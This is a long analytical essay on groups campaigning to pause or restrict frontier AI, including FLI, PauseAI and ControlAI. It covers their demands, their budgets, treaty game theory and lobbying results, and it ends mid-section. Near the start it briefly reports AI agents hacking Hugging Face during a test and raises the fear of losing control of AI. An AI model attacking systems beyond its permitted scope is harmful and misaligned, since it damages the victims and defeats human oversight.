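# Campaigns to pause or restrict AI: their influence, whom they must persuade, and whether safety research is a better use of money

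## Who campaigns to slow AI, what they ask for and who could grant it

Non-profit groups, scientists and some politicians are campaigning to make companies or governments delay, restrict or forbid the building of more capable AI. They target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Most of the groups devoted solely to this cause date from 2023 or later. Campaigners' demands range from a six-month halt to an indefinite worldwide ban.

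Campaigners most often cite loss of control. Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a proven method for keeping human control over what campaigners call superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Nobody knows at what level of capability the danger starts, so he would brake early. Competition adds to the danger because a company that stops to test loses ground to one that does not. Events in 2026 made the worry more concrete. Anthony Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face that summer during a test run by OpenAI, and that a UN-backed scientific panel then warned that safeguards were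 "unravelling". Other people want AI slowed for more immediate reasons, such as fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

### The demands

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The best-known call for a timed pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that other AI research, and products already on the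 market, could carry on. A timed pause is simple to state and fairly easy to grant, but it ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything.

PauseAI, an international volunteer organisation, wants the halt to last until developers know how to build frontier AI safely and can keep it under democratic control. The second condition is political, so no laboratory result could satisfy it. PauseAI (2024) also accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case the halt would never end. Its proposal covers any model with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), any that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and any that its makers expect to outperform GPT-4. By 2026 ordinary commercial models were well past these thresholds, so applying them literally would now stop far more models than in 2023. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* avoids the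 problem by asking for a halt to "frontier AI development" without giving a figure.

A ban on superintelligence would make it illegal to build superintelligence but leave other AI legal. ControlAI, a group that mainly lobbies legislators, asks for this, and so do the signatories of FLI's 2025 statement. The attraction is that nobody has to give up a product they already use, but whether that is true depends on how superintelligence is defined. FLI defines it as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill now before the US Congress, sets a much lower threshold. It includes systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A regulator could plausibly apply the first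 half of that definition to models on sale today, and the ban would then take them off the market. The bill also contains a conditional pause, which would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

Licensing and testing rules would let companies continue developing AI if they met requirements at each stage. In September 2026 Aguirre, FLI's president and chief executive, asked every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also called for a narrow halt on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. How restrictive licensing is depends on the test companies must pass. If they must guarantee that a system is controllable, as Aguirre wants, and nobody can give that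 guarantee, licensing amounts to a conditional pause.

The most modest demand is for the ability to slow down later. Governments would build registers of AI chips, inspection methods and legal powers, then decide whether to use them. People who disagree about whether to stop now can agree on this. FLI's 2023 letter called for tracking large pools of computing power as well as for a pause. "Pacing" means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances, so it covers the whole range of demands, with a pause as the extreme case. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the word in his farewell address to world leaders in September 2026.

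### From a scholarly aside to mass petitions

For years, authors who mentioned stopping AI research mostly dismissed the idea. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed responses to the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). They did not think proposals to give up the research altogether were viable, and knew of no general-purpose technology that societies had permanently given up. In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, complained that people who feared AI had barely considered slowing it. She pointed out that societies had held back valuable technologies before, including nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering, without anything like a world government.

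Three months later FLI published its pause letter, which has 31,810 signatures according to the institute's page. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed it, as did Elon Musk.

Unlike FLI, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, asked for nothing specific in its *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023. The statement's single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the heads of the companies whose work FLI had asked to halt. They could sign because the statement committed them to no policy. Campaigners have quoted it ever since, and it is good evidence that the industry's leaders took the danger seriously, but not that they favoured a pause.

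The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, again made a demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early supporters, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The company heads of 2023 are not on that list. Russell, who signed, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since the prohibition has conditions for lifting it, although ControlAI campaigns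 for much the same thing and calls it a prohibition.

Signature counts for the 2025 statement vary with the date and the page. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 15,000 on launch day. The statement's site has shown 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and FLI's list of its open letters has shown 134,015. Anyone can add a name to such a list. The totals measure reach, but are weak evidence of how many signatories would do anything further.

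### The groups

| Group | Founded | Demand | Main methods | Latest known budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Worldwide pause on frontier AI until it is safe and under democratic control | Volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, protests, amateur lobbying | Under $600,000 in total over three years |
| PauseAI US | About 2024, as a separate non-profit | Treaty to pause frontier AI | Over 50 local groups, media work, constituents' meetings with lawmakers | – |
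| ControlAI | 2023 | Ban on superintelligence | Briefings for lawmakers, work with journalists and video creators, letters to representatives | – |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met; licensing and liability | Open letters, policy work, advertising, grants | No total; a "multimillion dollar" US campaign in 2026 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Treaty to halt development worldwide | Draft treaty, research on verification, a popular book | – |
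| Stop AI | 2024 | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Civil disobedience at AI companies' offices | – |

The known sums are small. Da Rui and Fournes gave PauseAI's total in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for donations in which they also warned that the organisation's funds would last only until October 2026. PauseAI US, which has its own leadership, was trying to raise $10,000 for software to track supporters' calls to Congress and had reached $6,375. FLI is much larger, with more than 35 full-time staff. MIRI has the longest history of the six, and the most unusual for this debate. It spent most of its life on safety research, the technical work of making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and then moved its main effort to persuading the public and governments to stop.

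In 2026 much larger organisations began to add their support. Food & Water Watch's *Congress* is a petition for the Sanders–Casar bill from an established environmental group. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause and a global treaty. Online video creators who claim over 300 million subscribers between them launched Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI. The declaration calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, so the unions' endorsement does not mean that they support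 a pause.

### Who could grant it

Few people have the power to slow AI, and those who do have very different roles.

The US president holds several of these powers. His agencies control the export of advanced chips, and only he can negotiate a treaty on behalf of the country where most leading AI companies are based. Donald Trump has shown no wish to use these powers to slow AI. At the UN in September 2026, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and his resistance to more government oversight put him at odds with Altman, Amodei and Musk, who head AI companies and are asking for rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

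Congress could restrict AI by law. The Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would create a cabinet-level department for AI, require federal approval before advanced systems go into use, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in the outgoing Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on far weaker rules. The Senate must approve any treaty by a two-thirds vote, so a president who wanted one would need support from both parties.

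China's leadership can direct domestic AI companies without waiting for a legislature that might refuse. Most of the methods in the table are useless there, because constituents' letters and briefings for elected members can only influence politicians who could lose their seats. Scientists may be a better channel, since the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement included professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

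AI companies can act most directly, since each can stop its own training runs without anyone's permission. But a halt binds only the company that makes it, and management can reverse it. Some employees of these companies want someone else to make the decision. A researcher on safety systems at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, though the engineer stressed that he did not speak for his employer.

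The chip supply chain is the least obvious target for campaigners. PauseAI describes two routes to its goal, a treaty and a "unilateral supply-chain pause". Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop. Activists could therefore lobby these companies, or the governments with leverage over them, instead of the whole world. Scher also describes a narrow supply chain, and cautiously estimates that about three factories produce all the main processor dies for AI chips.

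PauseAI's version is overstated. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, so a halt at Nvidia alone would send business to a competitor. TSMC and ASML are harder to replace, but even if both stopped completely, AI companies could still train on the chips they already own. Development would slow more each year, and China would have a strong reason to speed up its own chip manufacturing. None of the three companies has a commercial motive to stop, so in practice a halt would have to come from the American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments.

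Other governments can regulate their own markets and start negotiations. According to Aguirre, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. When a peer asked, in a written question tabled on 11 September 2026, what the government was discussing with other countries about regulating superintelligence, Lord Wood of Anfield's reply described shared research and testing with allied countries but mentioned no talks on limits (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

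### Why campaigners want an international agreement

In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI urges individual countries, especially the United States, to pause immediately, but concedes that no country or company will risk its competitive position for long unless the others stop too. This is the main argument for a treaty, though opponents of a pause use the same premise to argue that nobody should stop. A second argument for a treaty is that if superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere, as Scher holds, even a perfectly obeyed American ban would leave Americans exposed to a project elsewhere.

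In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory to work out when a joint halt would benefit the states that join it. (Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, work at FLI.) In their model, two rival states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from losing control of the AI, C, on the same scale. A rough calculation with their numbers puts the value of racing, for a state certain to win, at 0.85 − 0.15C, which stays above zero until C passes about 5.7. A government will therefore race if it thinks of lost control as an expensive accident, but not if it thinks of it as the end of the country.

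The full model also includes how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. When C is low and the rivals are close, both race, even if they expect it to end badly. When C is very high, each stops whatever the other does. Between these extremes, each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race but will pause only if the other does. A treaty is useful only in this middle range, because at lower values of C each side would gain by cheating, and at higher values both would stop without one. In another case, the leading state would rather pause, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a joint moratorium is limited but growing, because governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Nobody can measure C, so the model can't show which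 range the United States and China are in. It does show why campaigners work so hard to change what political leaders believe about the danger.

Proposals differ on how many countries would have to sign. PauseAI's calls for every UN member state to do so. Elmore, in *Pause World*, argues that a treaty between just the United States and China would remove much of the pressure to build recklessly, and others could join later. Draft texts have existed since *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would impose a worldwide moratorium above a set amount of computing power. MIRI's more recent draft has 16 articles. Countries would ban the largest training runs and put their AI chips in facilities monitored by an international agency. The threshold for monitoring would be roughly eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or $200,000 to $300,000 worth of hardware. Countries would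 also ban research that makes AI more capable, because better algorithms could make up for missing chips. Scher calls checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

PauseAI cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as proof that an AI treaty is possible. Scher also uses the CFC treaty as an example, but notes that the CFC market was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion when he spoke in 2025. Sales and company value aren't directly comparable, but on any measure the signatories of an AI treaty would be giving up far more.

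## The case for a mass movement

PauseAI's leaders welcome more briefings and policy papers, but they expect little from them until politicians face a constituency for slowing AI, meaning organised voters whom politicians can see and count. Da Rui and Fournes's 2026 appeal gives the example of an imaginary member of the European Parliament. An expert from ControlAI briefs her on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and she is more or less convinced but does nothing. To act, she would have to use up political capital, oppose an industry her government is courting, and move before colleagues who would rather wait. Her voters never write to her about AI, so she assumes they don't much care. If many of them had been writing for six months, she could have acted on the same briefing and defended her decision to her colleagues.

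One example offered in support of a mass movement comes from PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the organisation's position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, since asking for more public support is also a polite way to turn someone down. An Australian volunteer's experience is better evidence. A politician's staffer told the volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office, although surveys showed that about four fifths of people worried about its harms.

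Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, thinks concern for their reputations also keeps politicians quiet. Fund managers keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else, but go broke if they lose it alone. Politicians who warn about extinction before it is respectable similarly take a risk alone, and a large, visible movement would let them share it.

Governments sometimes act without such pressure. One sympathetic commenter on the appeal gave the example of the US government's suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which no visible constituency had demanded. Fournes conceded the point and narrowed his claim to lasting, internationally coordinated restrictions. These cost a powerful industry a great deal, and one president can lift another's overnight order just as quickly. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it makes the movement less important for emergency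 action than for keeping restrictions in place afterwards. Da Rui and Fournes also admit that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much stronger reasons to continue developing it.

### Five conditions for a pause

Da Rui and Fournes list five things that an international pause would require, and say that PauseAI can help to supply three of them.

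| Condition | Main supplier, in PauseAI's view |
| --- | --- |
| A public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing | PauseAI |
| Enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position | Experts and policy organisations |
| Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive | PauseAI |
| A technical and governance framework that is ready to use | Policy organisations |
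| The ability to turn a triggering event into political action | PauseAI |

PauseAI's claim to meet the third condition is the hardest to accept, because it has no groups in China and leaves the United States to a separate organisation. The fifth condition, the most distinctive part of the theory, is that a sudden event will open a short period in which a pause becomes politically possible. The idea comes from Mark and Paul Engler, who write about "moments of the whirlwind", when far more people join a cause than its organisations could have recruited. Such a moment might follow a warning shot, a visible AI incident short of catastrophe that changes what people think needs doing. A movement can use the moment only if it already has trained people and working groups, so donors who wait for the incident will be too late.

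PauseAI bases its account of what politicians notice on the work of Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who identified four qualities that matter: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. It uses this account to answer the complaint that thousands of clumsy letters will persuade nobody. It argues that the letters show that many people want the same thing and care enough to take the time to ask for it, while the expert briefings are meant to persuade. The experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person demonstrate the movement's worthiness.

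PauseAI's own tool Activoice weakens this argument, because it lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. A message that takes less effort shows less commitment, and a politician's office can probably tell. In Tasmania, one volunteer got the offer of a meeting by sending a single letter. Where almost nobody writes, the first few serious letters may have more influence than the next thousand quick ones. If so, a small organisation could do well with few supporters, and the case for a mass movement would be weaker.

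Da Rui and Fournes use another theorist, the movement strategist Bill Moyer, to explain how PauseAI fits in with other groups. Moyer thought that a lasting movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall if one is missing. "Citizens" understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. "Reformers" such as ControlAI and MIRI draft policy and brief officials, while "rebels" force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. PauseAI claims the remaining role, the "change agent", who organises citizens. It marches, as rebels do, but wants its marches to look mainstream and to show how many people are concerned. Da Rui and Fournes call Moyer's scheme a heuristic. It gives a reason to have all four kinds of group, but a donor can't use it to judge which kind is most short of money.

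### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI wants its membership to grow faster than its paid staff. Chapter leaders are supposed to teach other members to do the work, then help the best of them start their own groups. Da Rui and Fournes trace this method to Ella Baker's work in the US civil rights movement. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a first event with whoever has come forward in a city, then travels there to help with flyers and publicity. The new group joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if its leader leaves.

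Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went stood out mainly for their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, so PauseAI has good reason to recruit through friends and colleagues. McAdam's finding is weaker evidence on whether a chain of volunteers can keep going for years. PauseAI admits that some early groups folded when one or two people got busy or moved away. Around 200 people a month apply to volunteer, and the whole method depends on how many stay active, but the appeal has no figure for how many are still active a year later.

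Fast growth could also change what the movement stands for. To prevent this, PauseAI has reorganised as a federation. A small paid executive team has replaced a leadership group of about twenty, and national chapters run their own affairs under a shared charter, public positions and code of conduct. The central organisation can revoke a chapter's licence to use the PauseAI name. It is also taking ownership of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts, though it had not finished by mid-2026.

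These controls protect the name better than they protect the movement. PauseAI can expel a chapter, but it can't stop the chapter's members from following someone else. The controls also don't cover PauseAI US, which shares the name but has different leaders. One commenter argued that whatever either organisation does will reflect on the other, however often they explain that they are separate.

### What $600,000 has bought

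PauseAI's most substantial event so far was in Brussels in February 2026. About eighty people from fifteen countries came for training, and PauseAI also held a conference at the European Parliament, hosted by the MEP Ondřej Kolář, with Stuart Russell as the main speaker. Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. At the conference, Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, suggested extending the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development above certain levels of capability. His suggestion is the closest thing to a government restriction on frontier AI in da Rui and Fournes's account.

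That same month PauseAI helped to organise a march in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI usually puts attendance at 300, while Pull The Plug, a co-organiser that campaigns against AI's present harms, estimated about 500. PauseAI says the march was the largest protest about AI safety up to then. Its own first protest, in May 2023, drew only a handful of people.

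The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its call for the government to support red lines for AI. The French chapter has over a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. Sixty British policymakers signed the UK chapter's open letter to Demis Hassabis, and *TIME* revealed in its coverage that Google DeepMind had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the company did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but nobody outside the company knows what it would have done without the letter.

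This is a lot of activity for under $600,000, and the low cost is central to PauseAI's pitch to donors. But the figure leaves out a great deal of unpaid work, including two years of full-time work by Fournes himself. New donations would mostly pay for new hires or people who now work for free, so each additional dollar could easily buy less than the average dollar has so far.

| Annual budget | What PauseAI says it would do |
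| --- | --- |
| $300,000 | Keep the executive team and hold two training conferences a year |
| About $1 million | Hire directors of operations, policy and fundraising and two regional organisers; fund new chapters, mainly in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | Employ five regional organisers and public affairs staff in places such as the UK and EU; run its first paid campaigns; give chapters about ten times as much support |

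Even the survival budget is 50% larger than the average of about $200,000 a year that PauseAI has spent since 2023. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. The record is not yet enough to confirm this because, as he and da Rui acknowledge, the chapters had planned most of the successes of early 2026 before the new structure existed.

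### After October 2026

In the discussion under its appeal, PauseAI announced a donation that should fund it for about two months past October, and said it would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out. When PauseAI UK launched its separate appeal, it had enough money for about three months at minimal spending.

In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to the UK campaign within days, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and public warnings that AI might cause human extinction within years (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Joseph Miller, the chapter's director, had been one of two people at its first protest in 2023. He credited the surge to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and gone public with his fears.

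PauseAI was still active after October. Its French chapter called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty (Boero, *Une marche pour arrêter la course à l’IA va traverser Paris*, 2026). A week later PauseAI held what it described as its largest rally yet, with around 1,000 people (Mills, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026). It is unclear who paid for these events, or whether the executive team still draws salaries, since volunteers could have organised both. Grassroots AI safety groups were still short of money in late November, when Gates, who founded another one, described them as very underfunded compared with other AI safety work (*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, 2026).

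Autumn 2026 came closest so far to the "whirlwind" in PauseAI's theory, with mixed results. As the theory predicts, events brought in far more people than organisers had recruited. PauseAI also turned some of that interest into a rally more than three times the size of its own count for the London march. But the rally's 1,000 people were few compared with the tens of thousands of sign-ups. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), a profile of PauseAI's Benjamin Schmidt, ran under a headline about why fear of AI drives so few people onto the streets.

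Politicians did respond, at least in words. On the day PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said that the government should "heed the warnings" and was ready to work with other countries. But she was referring to warnings from people "at the forefront" of developing AI, so it is hard to credit the protesters. PauseAI could reply that it entered the autumn nearly broke, and that a properly funded movement would have done more. That may be true, but it also means that poor results at the present budget are weak evidence against the theory.

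### The objection from geography

American companies build most frontier AI, and Chinese companies build much of the rest. One commenter who thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available said they weren't donating mainly because the group was absent from both countries. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it originated with policymakers in Washington rather than Canberra, but admitted having no evidence for the number.

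The penalty for campaigning in Australia instead of the United States is probably much larger than three to one, because someone would still have to persuade the American president and the Senate to back a treaty that Australia proposed. If three to one were right, the objection would be fairly weak. Campaigning in Australia would be as good a use of money as campaigning in the United States if the Australian government were three times easier to persuade, which is plausible for a smaller country with no leading AI company to protect.

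PauseAI's volunteers replied that every country has some influence over others. Australia is on good terms with the United States and trades heavily with China. Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore might be able to propose terms that neither superpower would see as giving in to the other. Da Rui and Fournes add that some government has to convene the talks, as Britain did for the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They also say that visible movements in many countries would weaken the belief that the other side will never stop.

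These are good answers if the US and Chinese governments would each pause provided the other did, because then they mainly lack trust and a go-between, and third countries can help with both. If either government would rather race, pressure from Australia gives it little reason to stop. The volunteer who made the argument about Australia's influence still puts the chance of a pause treaty well below 50%. In Asia, PauseAI had contacts by mid-2026 but no organised presence, and its plans to found chapters depend on raising about $1 million a year.

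Other organisations have mobilised Americans around a similar demand. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on 20 October 2026 and listed 18 partners, including National Nurses United, Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, but not PauseAI or PauseAI US. Activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of the protest, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). PauseAI may still be right that nobody else is building a movement for a pause across several continents, but organisations with far more members than PauseAI are already involved in the United States, where such a movement would matter most.

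### Drift and co-option

PauseAI has published its own list of ways in which the movement could fail or do harm.

| Failure | Early sign | Safeguard | Reversible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People see the movement as asking the West to stop while China wins | Supporters of the race quote PauseAI's material | Demand only a binding international treaty; expand in Asia | Yes |
| The public takes it for a movement against technology | Press coverage or supporters use anti-technology language | Keep to a positive message; stay apart from general hostility to AI | Yes, slowly |
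| Outsiders capture it, or it drifts from its purpose | Chapters depart from the core values | Charter, code of conduct, revocable brand licence | Yes |
| People associate it with violence | Any faction in or near PauseAI advocates or uses violence | Strict non-violence; publicly disown any such faction | Only if PauseAI acts fast |
| It takes money or attention that would do more good elsewhere | Hard to observe; donors might switch from other valuable work | Look for new donors; shrink or merge if others do better | Yes |

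Drift seems harder to reverse than the "reversible" column indicates. Revoking a licence deals with a rogue chapter, but the more likely problem is that new supporters have different goals. A volunteer director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks and grievances. PauseAI partly encourages this, since one of its 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", used fears about employment to start conversations about catastrophe.

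The London march tested whether such conversations work. Da Rui and Fournes write that at the citizens' assembly afterwards, people who had come because of AI's current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". One attendee disputes this, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and that nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had settled on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. The Australian chapter replied that it tries to bring every conversation back to extinction, and that it had asked a colleague to raise the matter at the federation's international meetings.

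Pull The Plug's next protest supports the attendee. On 5 December 2026 it marched to Downing Street, this time with Extinction Rebellion, and Mills reports that hundreds took part. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* complains of misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and calls for democratic oversight and regulation, but not for a pause. PauseAI gained numbers by working with Pull The Plug in February, but apparently did not persuade it to back a pause. The alliance also fits poorly with PauseAI's own rule about staying apart from general hostility to AI.

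Another commenter passed on a more worrying objection from a private discussion group. The objection is that when campaigners build up a lot of political will, more skilled political operators tend to take control of it, and those operators may want something quite different. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to restrain American railway companies but may have ended up helping them suppress competition. AI companies could similarly set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a seat on the panel that decides which AI research is allowed, and then shut down everyone's research except their own.

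A critic of this argument pointed out that companies can capture any regulator, whether or not a mass movement asked for it. That is fair, though a public movement may be easier to hijack than a private negotiation. PauseAI accepted that it must show its plan is robust. It says a single clear demand is hard to tamper with, staying non-partisan makes wholesale capture less likely, and committed members will notice when industry tries to mislead them. The Australian director recalled that when one volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines for AI companies, a colleague who had campaigned on climate warned within minutes that companies could abuse them, as they had with greenwashing.

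The single demand is the best of these defences. A company can claim to be developing AI responsibly without changing much, but it can't easily claim to have paused while it trains a larger model. Its weak point is exemptions. PauseAI wants the halt to last until developers know how to build frontier AI safely, so safety research must continue in the meantime, and the big AI companies will say that they are best placed to do it. Whether an exemption for them would be reasonable or would wreck the treaty depends on the wording. PauseAI generally leaves the wording to policy organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI, so it would rely on them to spot the loophole.

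## The case for persuading lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI says politicians do so little about superintelligence because hardly anyone has told them about it, a simpler explanation than PauseAI's. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, calls this the awareness gap. He argues that no government will commit money, diplomatic influence and years of attention to preventing superintelligence unless its leaders understand the danger, and that most of them have barely heard of it. When ControlAI started contacting British politicians in late 2024, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That count comes from lgonza and a co-author, members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI.

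ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. The group writes policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead up to it. Its staff then try to meet everyone involved in democratic decisions, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and ask each to take a public position. Miotti hopes this will eventually produce a coalition of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. These countries would ban superintelligence at home, sign agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and use inspections and sanctions against anyone who tried to build it.

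### From cold email to parliamentary bill

The plan for persuading legislators has five steps. Staff first write to politicians they don't know. If one agrees to a briefing, staff talk about extinction from the start, whereas PauseAI has sometimes led with jobs. Staff then ask the politician to sign a short statement. The fourth step is a public statement, and the last is action in parliament.

The signature matters partly for its effect on other politicians. If Fournes is right that they fear taking a risk alone, a public list of colleagues who have signed should make it easier for the next one to sign. ControlAI calls this building common knowledge, meaning that people know others also know about the danger. A signatory can later speak in public, propose an amendment or introduce a bill. Each of these steps takes more time and puts the signatory's reputation at greater risk than the last,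 so ControlAI should expect fewer people to take each one.

Lawmakers who sign the statement endorse much less than ControlAI wants. It repeats the 2023 extinction warning, adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but it doesn't mention a pause or a ban. Labour had already promised such regulation in its 2024 election manifesto (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the government to keep its own promise, which carries relatively little political risk.

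### Results in Britain

By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had begun with no parliamentary contacts and had only about three staff working full-time on British politicians. They had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the Prime Minister's office. The supporters named on ControlAI's website include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds.

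Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% signed after one. This figure excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting had properly begun. Even if 160 meetings had each been with a different unconvinced politician, that rate would have produced only about 78 of the roughly 125 signatures. The other 47 or so came some other way, which suggests that many signatories needed little persuading.

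The rate also covers only people who were willing to meet. Miotti says ControlAI wrote to every lawmaker in the UK. The Commons and Lords together have roughly 1,400 members, so at most about one in nine has had a meeting. Politicians who accept an invitation to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore it. The rate will therefore probably fall as ControlAI works through the rest, and a new adviser would probably collect fewer signatures than the first three did.

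Even so, these are good results. Nearly half of the politicians who heard the argument in person signed the statement, though in 2024 it would have been reasonable to predict that politicians would find the subject too strange to put their names to. This fits ControlAI's view that ignorance was holding them back, at least from signing something this mild.

The results also bear on PauseAI's argument for mass letter-writing. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that the emails alone produced 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for every two meetings. The comparison slightly understates the case for emails, because they cost ControlAI almost nothing and may have made some politicians readier to meet. Still, it is hard to conclude from these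 numbers that the briefings depended on the letters.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

By May 2026, a single ControlAI employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI says its work there also led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI testified. Hearings put the campaigners' case on the record, but they don't commit lawmakers to supporting it.

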